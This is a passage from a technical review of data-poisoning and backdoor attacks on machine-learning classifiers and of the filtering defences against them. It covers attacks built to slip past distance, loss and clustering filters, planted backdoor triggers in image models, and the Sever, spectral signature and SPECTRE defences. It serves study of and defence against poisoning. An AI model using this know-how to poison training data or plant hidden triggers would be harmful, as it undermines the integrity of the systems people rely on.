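The rightmost factor measures how moving the example changes the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights. The inverse of H, the curvature of the training loss, converts that change into a change in the weights, and g measures how the test loss responds to the weights. After each step, the attack moves the example back to the nearest point that the filter accepts.

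This method can get stuck at a position that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. It is also slow on large data sets. IMDB has 89,527 features, so H written out in full would have about 8 billion entries.

**The KKT attack** removes the dependence between the two optimisations. The adversary first picks the weights it wants the defender to learn, which Koh and colleagues call decoy parameters. Good decoys have a high error on the test data but a low loss on the clean training data, because clean examples would pull the model away from weights that fit them badly, making such a decoy hard to impose.

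The adversary then looks for poison that makes training stop at the decoy, θ_d. Training stops where all the pulls balance, which is the condition

(g_clean + ε · g_poison)/(1 + ε) + λθ_d = 0.

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the loss on the clean and the poisoned examples, and λθ_d comes from the penalty on large weights. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the general form of this balance in optimisation theory. The adversary knows every term except g_poison in advance, so it doesn't need to retrain the model during the search. It only has to find positions for the poisoned examples that the filter accepts and that produce the required g_poison.

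**The min-max attack** adapts the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues, which repeatedly adds the accepted example with the highest loss. Koh and colleagues restrict it to examples that would have a low loss under the decoy parameters:

max over poison P of min over θ of [L_clean(θ) + ε · L_P(θ)], where P lies in the feasible set and ℓ(θ_d; x, y) ≤ τ for every example in P.

The last condition is new. If training ends near the decoy, the poison will have a low loss under the trained model, and the loss filter will keep it. The original attack lacked this condition, so the loss filter could catch it.

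Text needs a further step because all three searches can return fractional word counts. The researchers used randomized rounding, so a count of 2.3 becomes 3 with 30% probability and 2 otherwise. This preserves the average, but copies that were identical before rounding can come out different. In a document with many fractional counts, these differences add up and can break up a cluster that the nearest-neighbour filter would have accepted.

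### Results on the four data sets

With 3% poison and the filters running, the attacks had very different effects on the four data sets.

| Data set | Clean training examples | Features | Poisoned examples at 3% | Test error before | Test error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 54 | about 1% | about 8% |
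| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 390 | about 1% | barely changed |

A spam filter is useful at a 3% error rate but not at 24%. If all the poison passes, the defender also loses clean data, since the outlier filter deletes about 213 of the 4,261 Enron messages and all of them are clean.

The Dogfish result is more surprising because Steinhardt and colleagues, who also fitted their filters to the poisoned data, had found little damage on that dataset at 5% poison or less. An attack's failure may therefore reflect the attack's weakness as much as the filter's strength, at least where there is no certified upper limit on the damage.

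The attacks did little damage on MNIST-1-7, consistent with the low upper bound on the damage that Steinhardt and colleagues computed for it. Ones and sevens are easy to tell apart, and the theory of when filtering can work explains why such data resists poisoning.

### Why a stronger penalty can help the adversary

Koh and colleagues found that regularization, the penalty on large weights, can make a model easier to poison. A defender might still choose it because it limits how far any single example can move the model and can be strengthened by changing one number.

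The invented data gives an example of this. With λ at 1 and 30 poisoned copies at (−80, 60), training settled on the weights (0.50, 0.68). The large second weight fit the poisoned copies, and the first weight let the classifier still label every clean example correctly.

Without poison, raising λ to 100 shrinks the weights to (0.02, 0), and the classifier still makes no mistakes. With the 30 copies, the weights become roughly (−0.001, 0.015). The first weight is negative, so the classifier gets every clean example wrong.

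Training can no longer produce a second weight of 0.68, because the penalty on that weight alone would be about 23, while a model with all its weights at zero has an average loss of only 1. The poison therefore has to overcome the clean data's pull on the first weight. The clean data pulls that weight up with a strength of 2, and the poison can pull it down with a strength of up to 0.03 × 80 = 2.4, which is enough.

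The poison also has zero loss under the new weights, while each clean example has a loss of about 1, so a loss filter would keep all the poison and delete only clean data. The effect requires very distant poison, which the slab filter would remove in this example. The example is also far simpler than real data. Still, a defender can't assume a stronger penalty is safer.

### An adversary who knows less

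Koh and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the adversary in these experiments knows too much. They argue that a defence should not depend on secrecy, and that an attacker can sometimes realistically know the test data. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every story from a certain website has chosen the inputs that matter, and the defender does not know them.

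That reply works less well for an indiscriminate attack, where the adversary wants errors on ordinary inputs it has not seen. Koh and colleagues tested this case by withholding the test set from the adversary.

| Attack | Test error on Enron, test set unseen |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3% |
| Influence | 10.9% |
| KKT | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 19.0% |

All three attacks still did serious damage, and the strongest kept most of its effect. This makes sense for a linear model on ordinary data, because a boundary that is wrong for one sample of emails will usually be wrong for another sample from the same source. The influence attack did the least damage, probably in part because it follows the test loss at every step, whereas the KKT and min-max attacks need test data only to choose a good decoy.

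This answers only part of the objection. All three attacks use the clean training data, either to compute the pull the poison has to overcome or to predict the filter's limits. An adversary could collect similar data for a classifier trained on public reviews, but would have to guess for one trained on a company's internal mail, where the 24% figure is better read as a worst case than a forecast.

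Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) assumed a weaker adversary in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. Their FAIL framework describes an adversary by its knowledge of the features, learning algorithm and training instances, and by its leverage, meaning which features it can change. They then designed StingRay, an attack meant to work when the adversary's knowledge is incomplete.

StingRay is a targeted attack, aimed at a single input. The adversary starts from genuine examples that resemble the target and carry the label it wants the target to receive. It copies some of the target's features into them, but few enough that the label still looks right. The poisoned examples also have to be inconspicuous as a group, so the attack limits how much they reduce the model's overall accuracy.

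The researchers tested StingRay on image recognition, Android malware detection, software exploit prediction and data breach prediction, using three learning algorithms in total. The attack could get past two existing defences. The defences they tested included Reject On Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues had already found to be weak against an attack on a single input.

StingRay and the attacks of Koh and colleagues support each other, but they test different things. StingRay is evidence that an adversary does not need full knowledge to cause one particular error, while the Enron tests are evidence that an adversary with nearly full knowledge can cause errors in general. Neither establishes how much general damage an outsider with only a rough idea of the training data could do.

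### Filters that look for clusters

If strong attacks put their poison in clusters, a defender could look for those clusters. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, tested four filters based on this idea against one attack.

Beta Poisoning, which Cinà, Vascon and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids the bilevel problem. The adversary mixes several genuine examples of the target class into a new example that sits where that class is most dense, and gives it the label of the other class. With enough of these examples, no straight boundary can separate the two classes. The attack takes little compute and is effective mainly against linear models.

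The method leaves a pattern. Mixtures of typical examples fall near the average of their class, so the poison forms a tight group around the centre of the class it does not claim to belong to. The four filters look for this pattern in different ways:

- The proximity filter computes each example's average distance to its nearest neighbours and removes those for which the distance is unusually small.
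- The neighbourhood filter compares the majority label among an example's nearest neighbours with the majority among twice as many neighbours, and removes the example if the two differ.
- The clustering filter sorts the examples of one class into groups by their distance to the centre of the other class, and removes the nearest group.
- The mean-distance filter applies a simple cut-off to that same distance.

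The proximity filter turns the usual nearest-neighbour filter upside down, because it removes examples that have too many others nearby.

The clustering and mean-distance filters also avoid the shifting centres that make ordinary distance filters unreliable. Gulciftci and Gursoy measure distance from the centre of the target class, which the poison does not move because it does not carry that class's label.

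The experiments tested the attack at a 20% poison rate on two pairs of image classes: the digits 4 and 6 from MNIST, and airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On both data sets, the proximity and mean-distance filters removed all the poison and no clean examples. The clustering filter did the same on MNIST and nearly as well on CIFAR-10, where about 5% of the examples it flagged were clean.

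The neighbourhood filter also found almost all the poison, but it raised many false alarms. On MNIST only 54.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it wrongly removed roughly one clean example in five. Clean examples near the boundary between the classes often have neighbours from more than one class, and these are the examples that help a classifier most. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection, the other three filters still found at least 96% of the poison, with few or no false alarms.

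These results are strong, but the attack's designers had not planned for the filters. Koh and colleagues also began with attacks of this kind. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave attacks optimised to evade their filters to future work. They also chose each filter's settings to give the best accuracy, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. The proximity filter worked perfectly with a distance threshold between 3 and 5, but below 3 it missed poison and above 5 it removed clean data. The best threshold may differ for other data, and the researchers expect the filter to struggle where clean examples lie close together.

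The proximity filter also has more trouble detecting small amounts of poison. By default, it averages over the nearest 10% of the whole data set. At a poison rate of 20%, all of a poisoned example's neighbours can be poison. With 1,000 clean examples and 30 poisoned ones, the neighbourhood contains 103 examples, of which at most 29 can be poison. The rest are clean and further away, so the poisoned example's average distance rises and it is harder to distinguish. A smaller neighbourhood would help, but to choose its size the defender would have to guess the size of the attack.

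Looking for clusters makes attacks like those of Koh and colleagues harder. Their theorem shows that two positions are enough, but an attacker could use more. Poison split into many small groups could have enough neighbours to pass the usual nearest-neighbour filter without forming one conspicuous cluster. Clean data forms clusters too. Spammers send the same message thousands of times, so a rule that deletes tight groups of near-identical emails would remove some of the most useful examples of spam.

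## Theorems on when filtering can and cannot work

The attacks that multiplied the Enron spam classifier's error by eight barely affected MNIST-1-7. To find out why, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, with 3% poison and no outlier filter, in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one data set, so the differences in damage between data sets come largely from the data.

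### Why some data sets resist poisoning

| Data set | Clean error | Error added by 3% poison | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
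| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the clean data projected onto the weight vector of a classifier trained without poison. The gap is the distance between the two class means along this direction. One column divides the gap by the standard deviation within a class, and the other divides it by the distance between the most extreme points an adversary may submit. On Enron, the gap is barely larger than the standard deviation and about 1% of that distance.

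Clean error is a poor predictor of how much damage poisoning can do. The Adult dataset has a high clean error but is hard to poison. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages closest to the decision boundary, which cut the clean error to 0.2% but left the data as vulnerable as before.

Suya and colleagues prove the pattern exactly for one simple case. Each input is a single number, the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, and training chooses only a threshold and which side of it is positive. The adversary may submit any number between −u and u. The best attack puts all its positive examples at −u and all its negative ones at u.

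Suppose the curves have their centres at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary adds 3% poison. Reversing the classifier would raise its average hinge loss on the clean data from about 0.08 to 3.0. Each poisoned example has a loss of about 1 + u before the reversal and none after it. Training therefore reverses the classifier only if 0.03 × (1 + u) exceeds 2.9, which requires u to be at least 96. If u is smaller, the adversary can shift the threshold only slightly, which raises the error from 2.3% to 2.4%. If the centres are at −0.5 and 0.5, a u of 27 is enough for a reversal. Real classifiers respond less abruptly, because training can also change the size of the weights.

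For general data, Suya and colleagues have only an upper bound, which is Steinhardt and colleagues' ceiling U(θ) evaluated at the clean model's weights. Even after they searched for weights that would lower it, the ceilings at 3% poison were 20.1% error on MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% on Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The bound therefore does not prove that unfiltered MNIST-1-7 is safe. Steinhardt and colleagues had certified much lower ceilings with oracle filters, against ten times as much poison.

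Two experiments on MNIST-1-7 suggest that the gap and the range cause the differences. When Suya and colleagues let poisoned pixels take values up to 10 instead of 1, the added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. When they replaced examples far from the boundary with copies of examples close to it, the added error rose to 8.1 points.

### What the distance and slab filters add

Filters shrink the permitted range. Suya and colleagues repeated the attacks on three data sets protected by both the distance and slab filters. They used 10% poison on MNIST-1-7 because 3% had so little effect.

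| Data set and poison | Added error, no filter | Added error, filtered | Clean error, no filter | Clean error, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7, 10% | 7.7 points | 1.0 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Dogfish, 3% | 8.7 points | 4.3 | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Enron, 3% | 31.9 points | 25.6 | 2.9% | 3.2% |

(They give the unfiltered figure for Dogfish as 7.9 in one comparison and 8.7 in this one.) The filters helped least on Enron, the data set that needed them most. They raised its ratio of gap to range from 0.01 to 0.11, which is better than the ratio for Dogfish without a filter, but its ratio of gap to spread stayed at 1.18. On MNIST-1-7 the filters doubled the clean error, and the defender bears that increase even if nobody attacks.

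Better features can widen the gap. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from image networks of increasing quality. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the added error fell, and the correlation between that error and each ratio was −0.98. The defender needs a feature network that has not been poisoned.

### Poison that looks ordinary one point at a time

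Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate despite bad data, partly remedies the looseness of distance filters on data with many features. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain the approach in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, using the example of estimating an average.

Suppose the clean examples have 10,000 independent features, each with variance 1, so that nearly every example lies about 100 from the centre. The adversary adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data and places it all at distance 100 in one direction, so a distance filter has to let it through. The poison makes up 0.03/1.03, or 2.9%, of the mixture, so it moves the average by about 2.9.

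Replacing the average with the median of each feature does not help, because the poison can shift every median by about 0.03. Over 10,000 features, these errors combine to about 0.03 × √10,000 = 3.

The poison does stand out by its direction. Clean examples have a variance of 1 along any line through the centre. Along the line that the poison lies on, the variance of the mixture is

0.971 × 1 + 0.029 × 0.971 × 100² ≈ 284.

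To avoid this signal, an adversary has to move the poison closer. Poison that adds only about 1 to the variance must lie about 6 from the centre along the line, and it moves the average by only 0.17. In general, if a share p of the data moves the average by δ, that share must lie on average δ/p away in the direction of the shift, which adds roughly δ²/p to the variance. A limit on the variance therefore also limits the shift, regardless of the number of features.

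| Features | Typical distance of a clean example | Shift that passes a distance filter | Shift that adds 1 to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 29 | 0.17 |

In the last column, the poison stays in the data and the defender may never find it, but it has little effect on the average. The adversary could also keep the poison at distance 100 and scatter it in random directions. It may then be indistinguishable from clean data, but its contributions to the average largely cancel. With 3,000 such points among 100,000 clean ones, the average moves by about 0.05. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a defender only has to remove the "consequential outliers", the ones that act together.

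### A filter that checks directions

The filtering algorithm that Diakonikolas and Kane describe repeats four steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the data and find the direction with the largest variance.
2. If that variance is not much larger than clean data would produce, stop and return the average of the remaining examples.
3. Otherwise, score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
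4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, delete every example that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

In the example with 10,000 features, the poison scores about 97² = 9,400, while a clean example rarely scores above 70. One round of filtering deletes all the poison, and the chance that it deletes any clean example is below 1%.

Against subtler poison the filter also deletes clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that whenever the variance is too high, the poisoned examples hold at least half of the total score, so each round is expected to remove at least as much poison as clean data. With a probability of at least two thirds, the procedure never loses more than 6ε of the clean examples, which is 18% at 3% poison. Their adversary is stronger than the one in the experiments on linear classifiers, since it may replace clean examples as well as add poisoned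 ones. (Their ε is accordingly a share of the whole data set.)

The covariance filter treats excess variance as a sign of an attack, so the defender has to know how much variance the clean data should have. The subspace filter that Koh and colleagues defeated uses almost the same calculation but treats the directions with the most variance as normal.

How much damage remains possible also depends on what is known about the clean data. Under each assumption about that data, no method can get its error below a certain level, however many examples it has. The figures here are for 3% poison and a variance of at most 1, leaving out constant factors.

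| What the defender knows about the clean data | Unavoidable error in the average | At ε = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.03 |
| Its variance is 1 and its tails are no heavier than a bell curve's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.06 |
| Only that its variance is at most 1 | √ε | 0.17 |

The proof for the bell curve starts with two clean distributions whose averages differ by about ε. The adversary can add poison to each to make the two mixtures identical, so a defender who sees the mixture can't tell which average is the true one.

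For clean data with light tails, the guarantees also require on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features and 3% poison, that is about 11 million examples. With only as many examples as features, chance alone gives clean data of this kind a measured variance of about 4 in some direction, and the defender would have to tolerate at least that much.

### Sever

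Classifiers are harder to protect than averages because the filter has to measure how each example affects the weights. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) does this by applying the covariance filter to gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights raises its loss fastest, and how fast the loss rises.

Sever trains the model as usual, computes each example's gradient at the trained weights, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. If they vary more than they would on clean data, it deletes examples whose gradients are far from the average in that direction and trains again. It stops when a round deletes nothing.

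The method works because training ends where the average gradient over all the examples is roughly zero. If the clean gradients alone do not average to zero there, the poisoned gradients must offset them. A small share of the data can do this only if its gradients are large and point the same way, which increases the variance. Large gradients that point in different directions do less harm because they mostly cancel.

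The guarantee assumes that, for every possible setting of the weights, the clean examples' gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and their average is within σ√ε of the true average gradient. Then, with at least 90% probability, Sever returns weights at which the true average gradient is no larger than a constant times σ√ε, plus the training algorithm's own error. The number of features does not appear in the bound. For a neural network, the bound means only that training ended near a flat point of the true loss, where the loss may still be high. For convex losses, it also limits how far the model's loss can be from the best possible.

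That limit is weak for a support vector machine at realistic poison rates. The extra hinge loss is on the order of ε^(1/4), or about 0.42 at 3% poison ignoring constants, while a model with all its weights at zero has a loss of only 1. The theorem also requires at least d/ε examples. With Enron's 5,116 features and 3% poison, that is about 170,000 examples, but the data set has only 4,137. So the evidence that Sever protects a spam filter comes from experiments.

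Diakonikolas and colleagues tested 96 settings of Koh and colleagues' attack on the Enron dataset. With 1% poison, the worst attack on Sever gave a test error of 7.3%. The worst errors for the other defences, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient size, were between 13.4% and 20.5%. With 3% poison, Sever's error was at most 7% on 42 of 48 attacks, but it reached 13.5% on one of the other six.

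On those six attacks, the model classified some of the poisoned examples correctly after the first round of training, so their gradients were zero and Sever missed them. Once Sever had deleted the more visible poison, the model began to misclassify these examples, and they received high scores. A third round of deletion brought the error on all six attacks down to at most 7.4%.

These results are much better than the 24% that Koh and colleagues reached against their five filters, but they are not quite a test against an adaptive adversary, because picking the worst of 96 attacks is weaker than designing one to exploit Sever's scoring rule. Diakonikolas and colleagues set the number of deletions using the true poison fraction, which a real defender would have to guess, and added the third round after seeing where two had failed. The theoretical version of Sever uses a stopping rule that depends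 on the variance, but the experiments used a fixed number of rounds.

In a second experiment, on predicting the activity of drug molecules, the researchers also tuned the attack to do as much damage as possible to Sever, but the prediction error stayed small. Under attacks tuned against the other defences, most of those defences did worse than no filter at all, because they deleted mainly clean data and so increased the poison's share of the data.

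Sever depends on clean gradients having no direction of unusually large variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that this appeared to hold on their data sets, but that data with a few directions of very large variance is common in practice. A covariance filter would wrongly flag such a direction as an attack.

### Planted features and natural ones

Nobody has a description of clean photographs as precise as "variance 1 in every direction". Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without such a description, a defender cannot separate backdoor examples from natural ones, even in principle.

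In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. The hats are a backdoor trigger, but a collection could also naturally contain many cats in hats. A filter given only the data would have to treat both collections alike, so if it deleted the planted hats, it would delete the natural ones too.

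An adversary could exploit some triggers without changing the training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes models more likely to classify them as deer.

Every defence against backdoors must therefore rely on an assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions, and each assumption suggests a way to defeat the defences that rely on it.

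| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in a network's learned features | The adversary designs the poison so that they mix |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean inputs | The labels are correct, as in some clean-label attacks |
| Features too common for the adversary to outnumber are enough for good accuracy | The model also needs rare features |

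Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. They reason that a backdoor has to use few examples to turn a model unaffected by the trigger into one controlled by it, so the trigger's strength must be high at some point. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

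To estimate how strongly training examples affect one another's predictions, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. They then searched for the group of examples that most strengthened one another's predictions and deleted the examples with the highest scores, which made up 10% of the data in most tests. Across eight backdoor attacks, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by about two or three percentage points.

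The assumption failed in one of the eight cases, where the poison made up 5% of the data. Half of that poison was enough to install the backdoor fully, so adding another poisoned example had almost no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training the models on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. The researchers could make this correction because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender would not know that the measurement had failed.

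### Comparing the data with a trusted set

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, by Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its main theorem is that every successful trigger attack is statistically detectable. The proof makes no assumption about the trigger's appearance or the adversary's computing power.

The defender needs both the suspect data set and one known to be clean. The test uses conformal prediction, which gives each possible label for an input a p-value, the share of known examples that fit their own labels at least as badly as the input fits that label. Labels with a p-value above a chosen level α form the prediction set. If the input comes from the same source as the known examples, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

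The test has three steps. The defender trains one model on the trusted data and another on the suspect data, computes a prediction set for the same input from each, and flags the input if the two sets have no label in common. An invented example is a stop sign with a sticker on it:

| Label | p-value, trusted data | p-value, suspect data |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 |

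At α = 0.05, the trusted data gives the set {stop} and the suspect data gives {speed limit}, so the test flags the sign. False alarms on clean data should be rare, because both sets will usually contain the true label. Each set misses the true label at most 5% of the time, so at most 10% of clean inputs can lead to a false alarm. Esfandiari and colleagues treat the two data sets as independent and get a bound of 9.75%.

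The theorem follows closely from its definition of a successful attack, which requires that the adversary's label for an input with the trigger be implausible under the trusted data and the only plausible label under the poisoned data. The two prediction sets then cannot overlap. This makes precise, for triggers, the old argument that harmful data must differ from clean data. It also compares trained models rather than single examples, so a poisoned example that looks ordinary can still be detected by its effect on the model.

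The definition covers only attacks that alter existing examples and their labels, so the theorem does not apply to an adversary who adds new data, or to one who trains the model with one label in order to induce another. An attack that only makes the adversary's label somewhat more plausible does not count as effective either. In the experiments on small photographs and traffic signs, the test missed far fewer poisoned inputs once there was enough poison for the backdoor to work.

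### Whether the two arguments conflict

Khaddaj and colleagues assume the defender has one data set and doesn't know what clean data looks like, while Esfandiari and colleagues give the defender a clean sample from the same source. This is a strong assumption of the kind that Khaddaj and colleagues say is unavoidable.

A model trained on trusted pictures would not connect hats with cats, but a model trained on the altered pictures would, so a strong enough backdoor would make their prediction sets disjoint. The tennis ball would not have this effect, because both models would have learned it from ordinary data and would give the same answer. In that case, nothing in the suspect data would be poisoned.

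The difficulty returns when clean data changes over time. The theorem requires the clean examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which rules out drift. If a city introduces a new stop sign design, models trained on last year's and this year's pictures may disagree about it even if neither set is poisoned. The test can show that a model learns something from the suspect data that it doesn't learn from the trusted data, but not whether an adversary put it there.

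### Filtering backdoors is as hard as learning despite them

Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that, under certain conditions, finding a training method that ignores backdoors in unfiltered data is no easier than filtering.

In the backdoor attack that Manoj and Blum study, the adversary takes examples of one class, applies a trigger that does not change their true class, and gives them the other label. This works if the model can learn both the adversary's rule and the correct one. Manoj and Blum define a model's memorization capacity as the number of regions outside the clean data on which it can learn arbitrary labels without making any error on clean inputs. In their setting, a backdoor is possible if the capacity for regions reachable by a permitted trigger is at least one, and impossible if it is zero.

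Suppose all clean positive examples lie at (2, 0) and all negative ones at (−2, 0), and the trigger adds 5 to the second coordinate. The adversary submits (−2, 5) with the label +1. A linear classifier with weights (1, 1) gives these three points scores of 2, −2 and 3, so it classifies every clean example correctly and labels any negative input with the trigger as +1. This is possible because the second coordinate is always 0 in the clean data, so its weight doesn't affect predictions there.

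If the clean data varies in only s of d directions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random direction makes a good trigger, so the adversary does not need to know the data. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the amount of clean data, so they can be a tiny share of the training set. The capacity can also be zero, as it is for linear classifiers that pass through the origin when the clean data fills a solid convex region around the origin.

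Manoj and Blum then compare two tasks: deleting enough poison that a model trained on the rest resists every permitted trigger, and learning such a model by any means. They prove that a method for either task yields a method for the other. A successful filter is enough to learn a resistant model when poison makes up at most a third of the data. Conversely, a learner that tolerates a given share of poison yields a filter for half that share, up to one sixth of the data.

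The proof assumes that the defender knows the set of possible triggers, and that none of them changes an input's true class. In the small example, the defender would know that adding up to 5 to the second number must not change the label. A classifier that obeys this rule cannot label (−2, 0) as −1 and (−2, 5) as +1, so the defender can detect the poison from the contradiction, even if (−2, 5) passes every distance filter. Manoj and Blum also tested this signal on handwritten digits. When they trained models to resist all small changes to the image, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples.

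A filter in this sense does much more than remove unusual examples, because it deletes whatever contradicts a model that ignores all permitted triggers. Finding that model may take too much computation. The equivalence also relies on the kind of assumption about triggers that a pasted hat violates. It therefore shows how hard filtering is, but does not provide a filter that can run on an image collection with unknown triggers.

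### Certificates from partitioned training

Another approach limits the effect of poison without trying to find it. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Levine and Feizi that divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. An added example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models vote "stop" and 30 vote "speed limit", 19 poisoned examples cannot change the result, whatever they contain. However, each model learns from little data. To withstand the 124 poisoned messages of the Enron experiments, the winning answer would need a lead of at least 249 votes, which requires at least 249 models, each trained on about 17 messages. Khaddaj and colleagues find that such methods lose considerable accuracy and certify protection only against very small numbers of poisoned examples.

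## Experiments on image networks: outliers in learned features

The distance filter works poorly on raw images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face recognition systems trained on about 600,000 photographs. In one attack they blended a faint pair of glasses into about 50 photographs of different people and labelled them all as the person they wanted to impersonate. The trained system then classified more than 90% of faces with those glasses as that person. Another attack needed only five poisoned photographs, all slight variations on one picture.

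To look for outliers, Chen and colleagues averaged the whole training set, measured each photograph's distance from that average and deleted the furthest 5%, about 30,000 photographs, none of which was poisoned. Photographs of faces differ mainly in lighting, pose and background, and a faint pair of glasses adds little to those differences. The filter also ignored the labels, so giving a face the wrong name did not move it further from the average. Counting the photographs of each person did not reveal the poisoning either, because the clean data already had far more photographs of some people than of others.

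### From pixels to learned features

Researchers therefore began to look for outliers inside the trained network. The last hidden layer of an image network produces the learned features, and a final linear layer computes the label from them. ResNet-20, a small network common in these experiments, condenses the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph into 64 features. Training discards much of the variation that does not help to predict the label, which leaves fewer irrelevant directions in which poison can escape detection.

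Suppose an adversary puts a trigger on a picture of a cat and labels it "airplane". The trained network classifies both this picture and real airplanes as "airplane", but it responds to wings and sky in the real pictures and to the trigger in the poisoned one, where the features of a cat are still present. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) proposed looking for this difference in the last hidden layer.

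The defender first has to train a network on the unfiltered data, because only a network that has learned the trigger will represent it strongly. The filter then uses that network's features to choose which images to delete, and the defender trains a second network on the rest.

### Three filters

**Activation clustering** takes the features of all images with the same label, compresses them to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the group with the nearest average. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means returns two groups whether or not the class contains poison. The defender also needs a rule for when to delete a group, such as only if it holds less than 35% of the class.

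k-means can also miss a small group. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images whose features vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and 150 poisoned images that vary in the same way around a centre at distance d. Cutting the whole class down the middle reduces the total squared distance to the group averages by about 3,300. Separating the poison from the rest reduces it by about 146d², so k-means finds the poison only if d is more than about 4.7. With 300 poisoned images, a distance of about 3.5 is enough.

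**Spectral signatures**, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), give each image a score:

score(xᵢ) = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

Here R(xᵢ) is the list of learned features for image xᵢ, R̄ is the average of these lists over all images with the same label, and v is the direction in which the features of that class vary most, found by singular value decomposition. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores in each class, typically 1.5 times as many as the poisoned images it expects. The score is the same as in the covariance filter from robust statistics, but this method does not compare the variance with what clean data should have.

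**SPECTRE**, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, deals with classes that have a lot of natural variation. Suppose the 5,000 clean images have a standard deviation of 3 along direction A and 1 along direction B. The larger spread along A may arise because some airplanes are in the sky and others on the ground. The 150 poisoned images lie 8 away from the clean centre along B.

| Features | Variance along A | Variance along B |
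|---|---|---|
| As the network produces them | 9 | 2.8 |
| Rescaled with a robust estimate of the clean variance | 1 | 2.8 |
| Rescaled with the measured variance | 1 | 1 |

Spectral signatures would score the images along A, where the poison looks ordinary. SPECTRE first estimates the average and covariance of the clean features with robust methods, so a small share of poison barely changes the estimates. It then uses them to rescale the features so that clean data should have a variance of 1 in every direction. After rescaling, B has the largest variance, and along B a poisoned image scores about 60, while a clean one rarely scores above 15. Rescaling with the variance measured on all the images would hide the poison, because that variance includes the poison's contribution. SPECTRE's actual score, called QUE, combines several directions and gives the most weight to those with the most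 excess variance.

### The assumption that poison separates

All three filters assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label form separate groups in the features, while a class without poison forms a single group. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons why this often holds. The trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so the network may learn a very strong signal for it. The network may also learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with the ordinary task, so nothing in training would bring the features of poisoned and clean images together.

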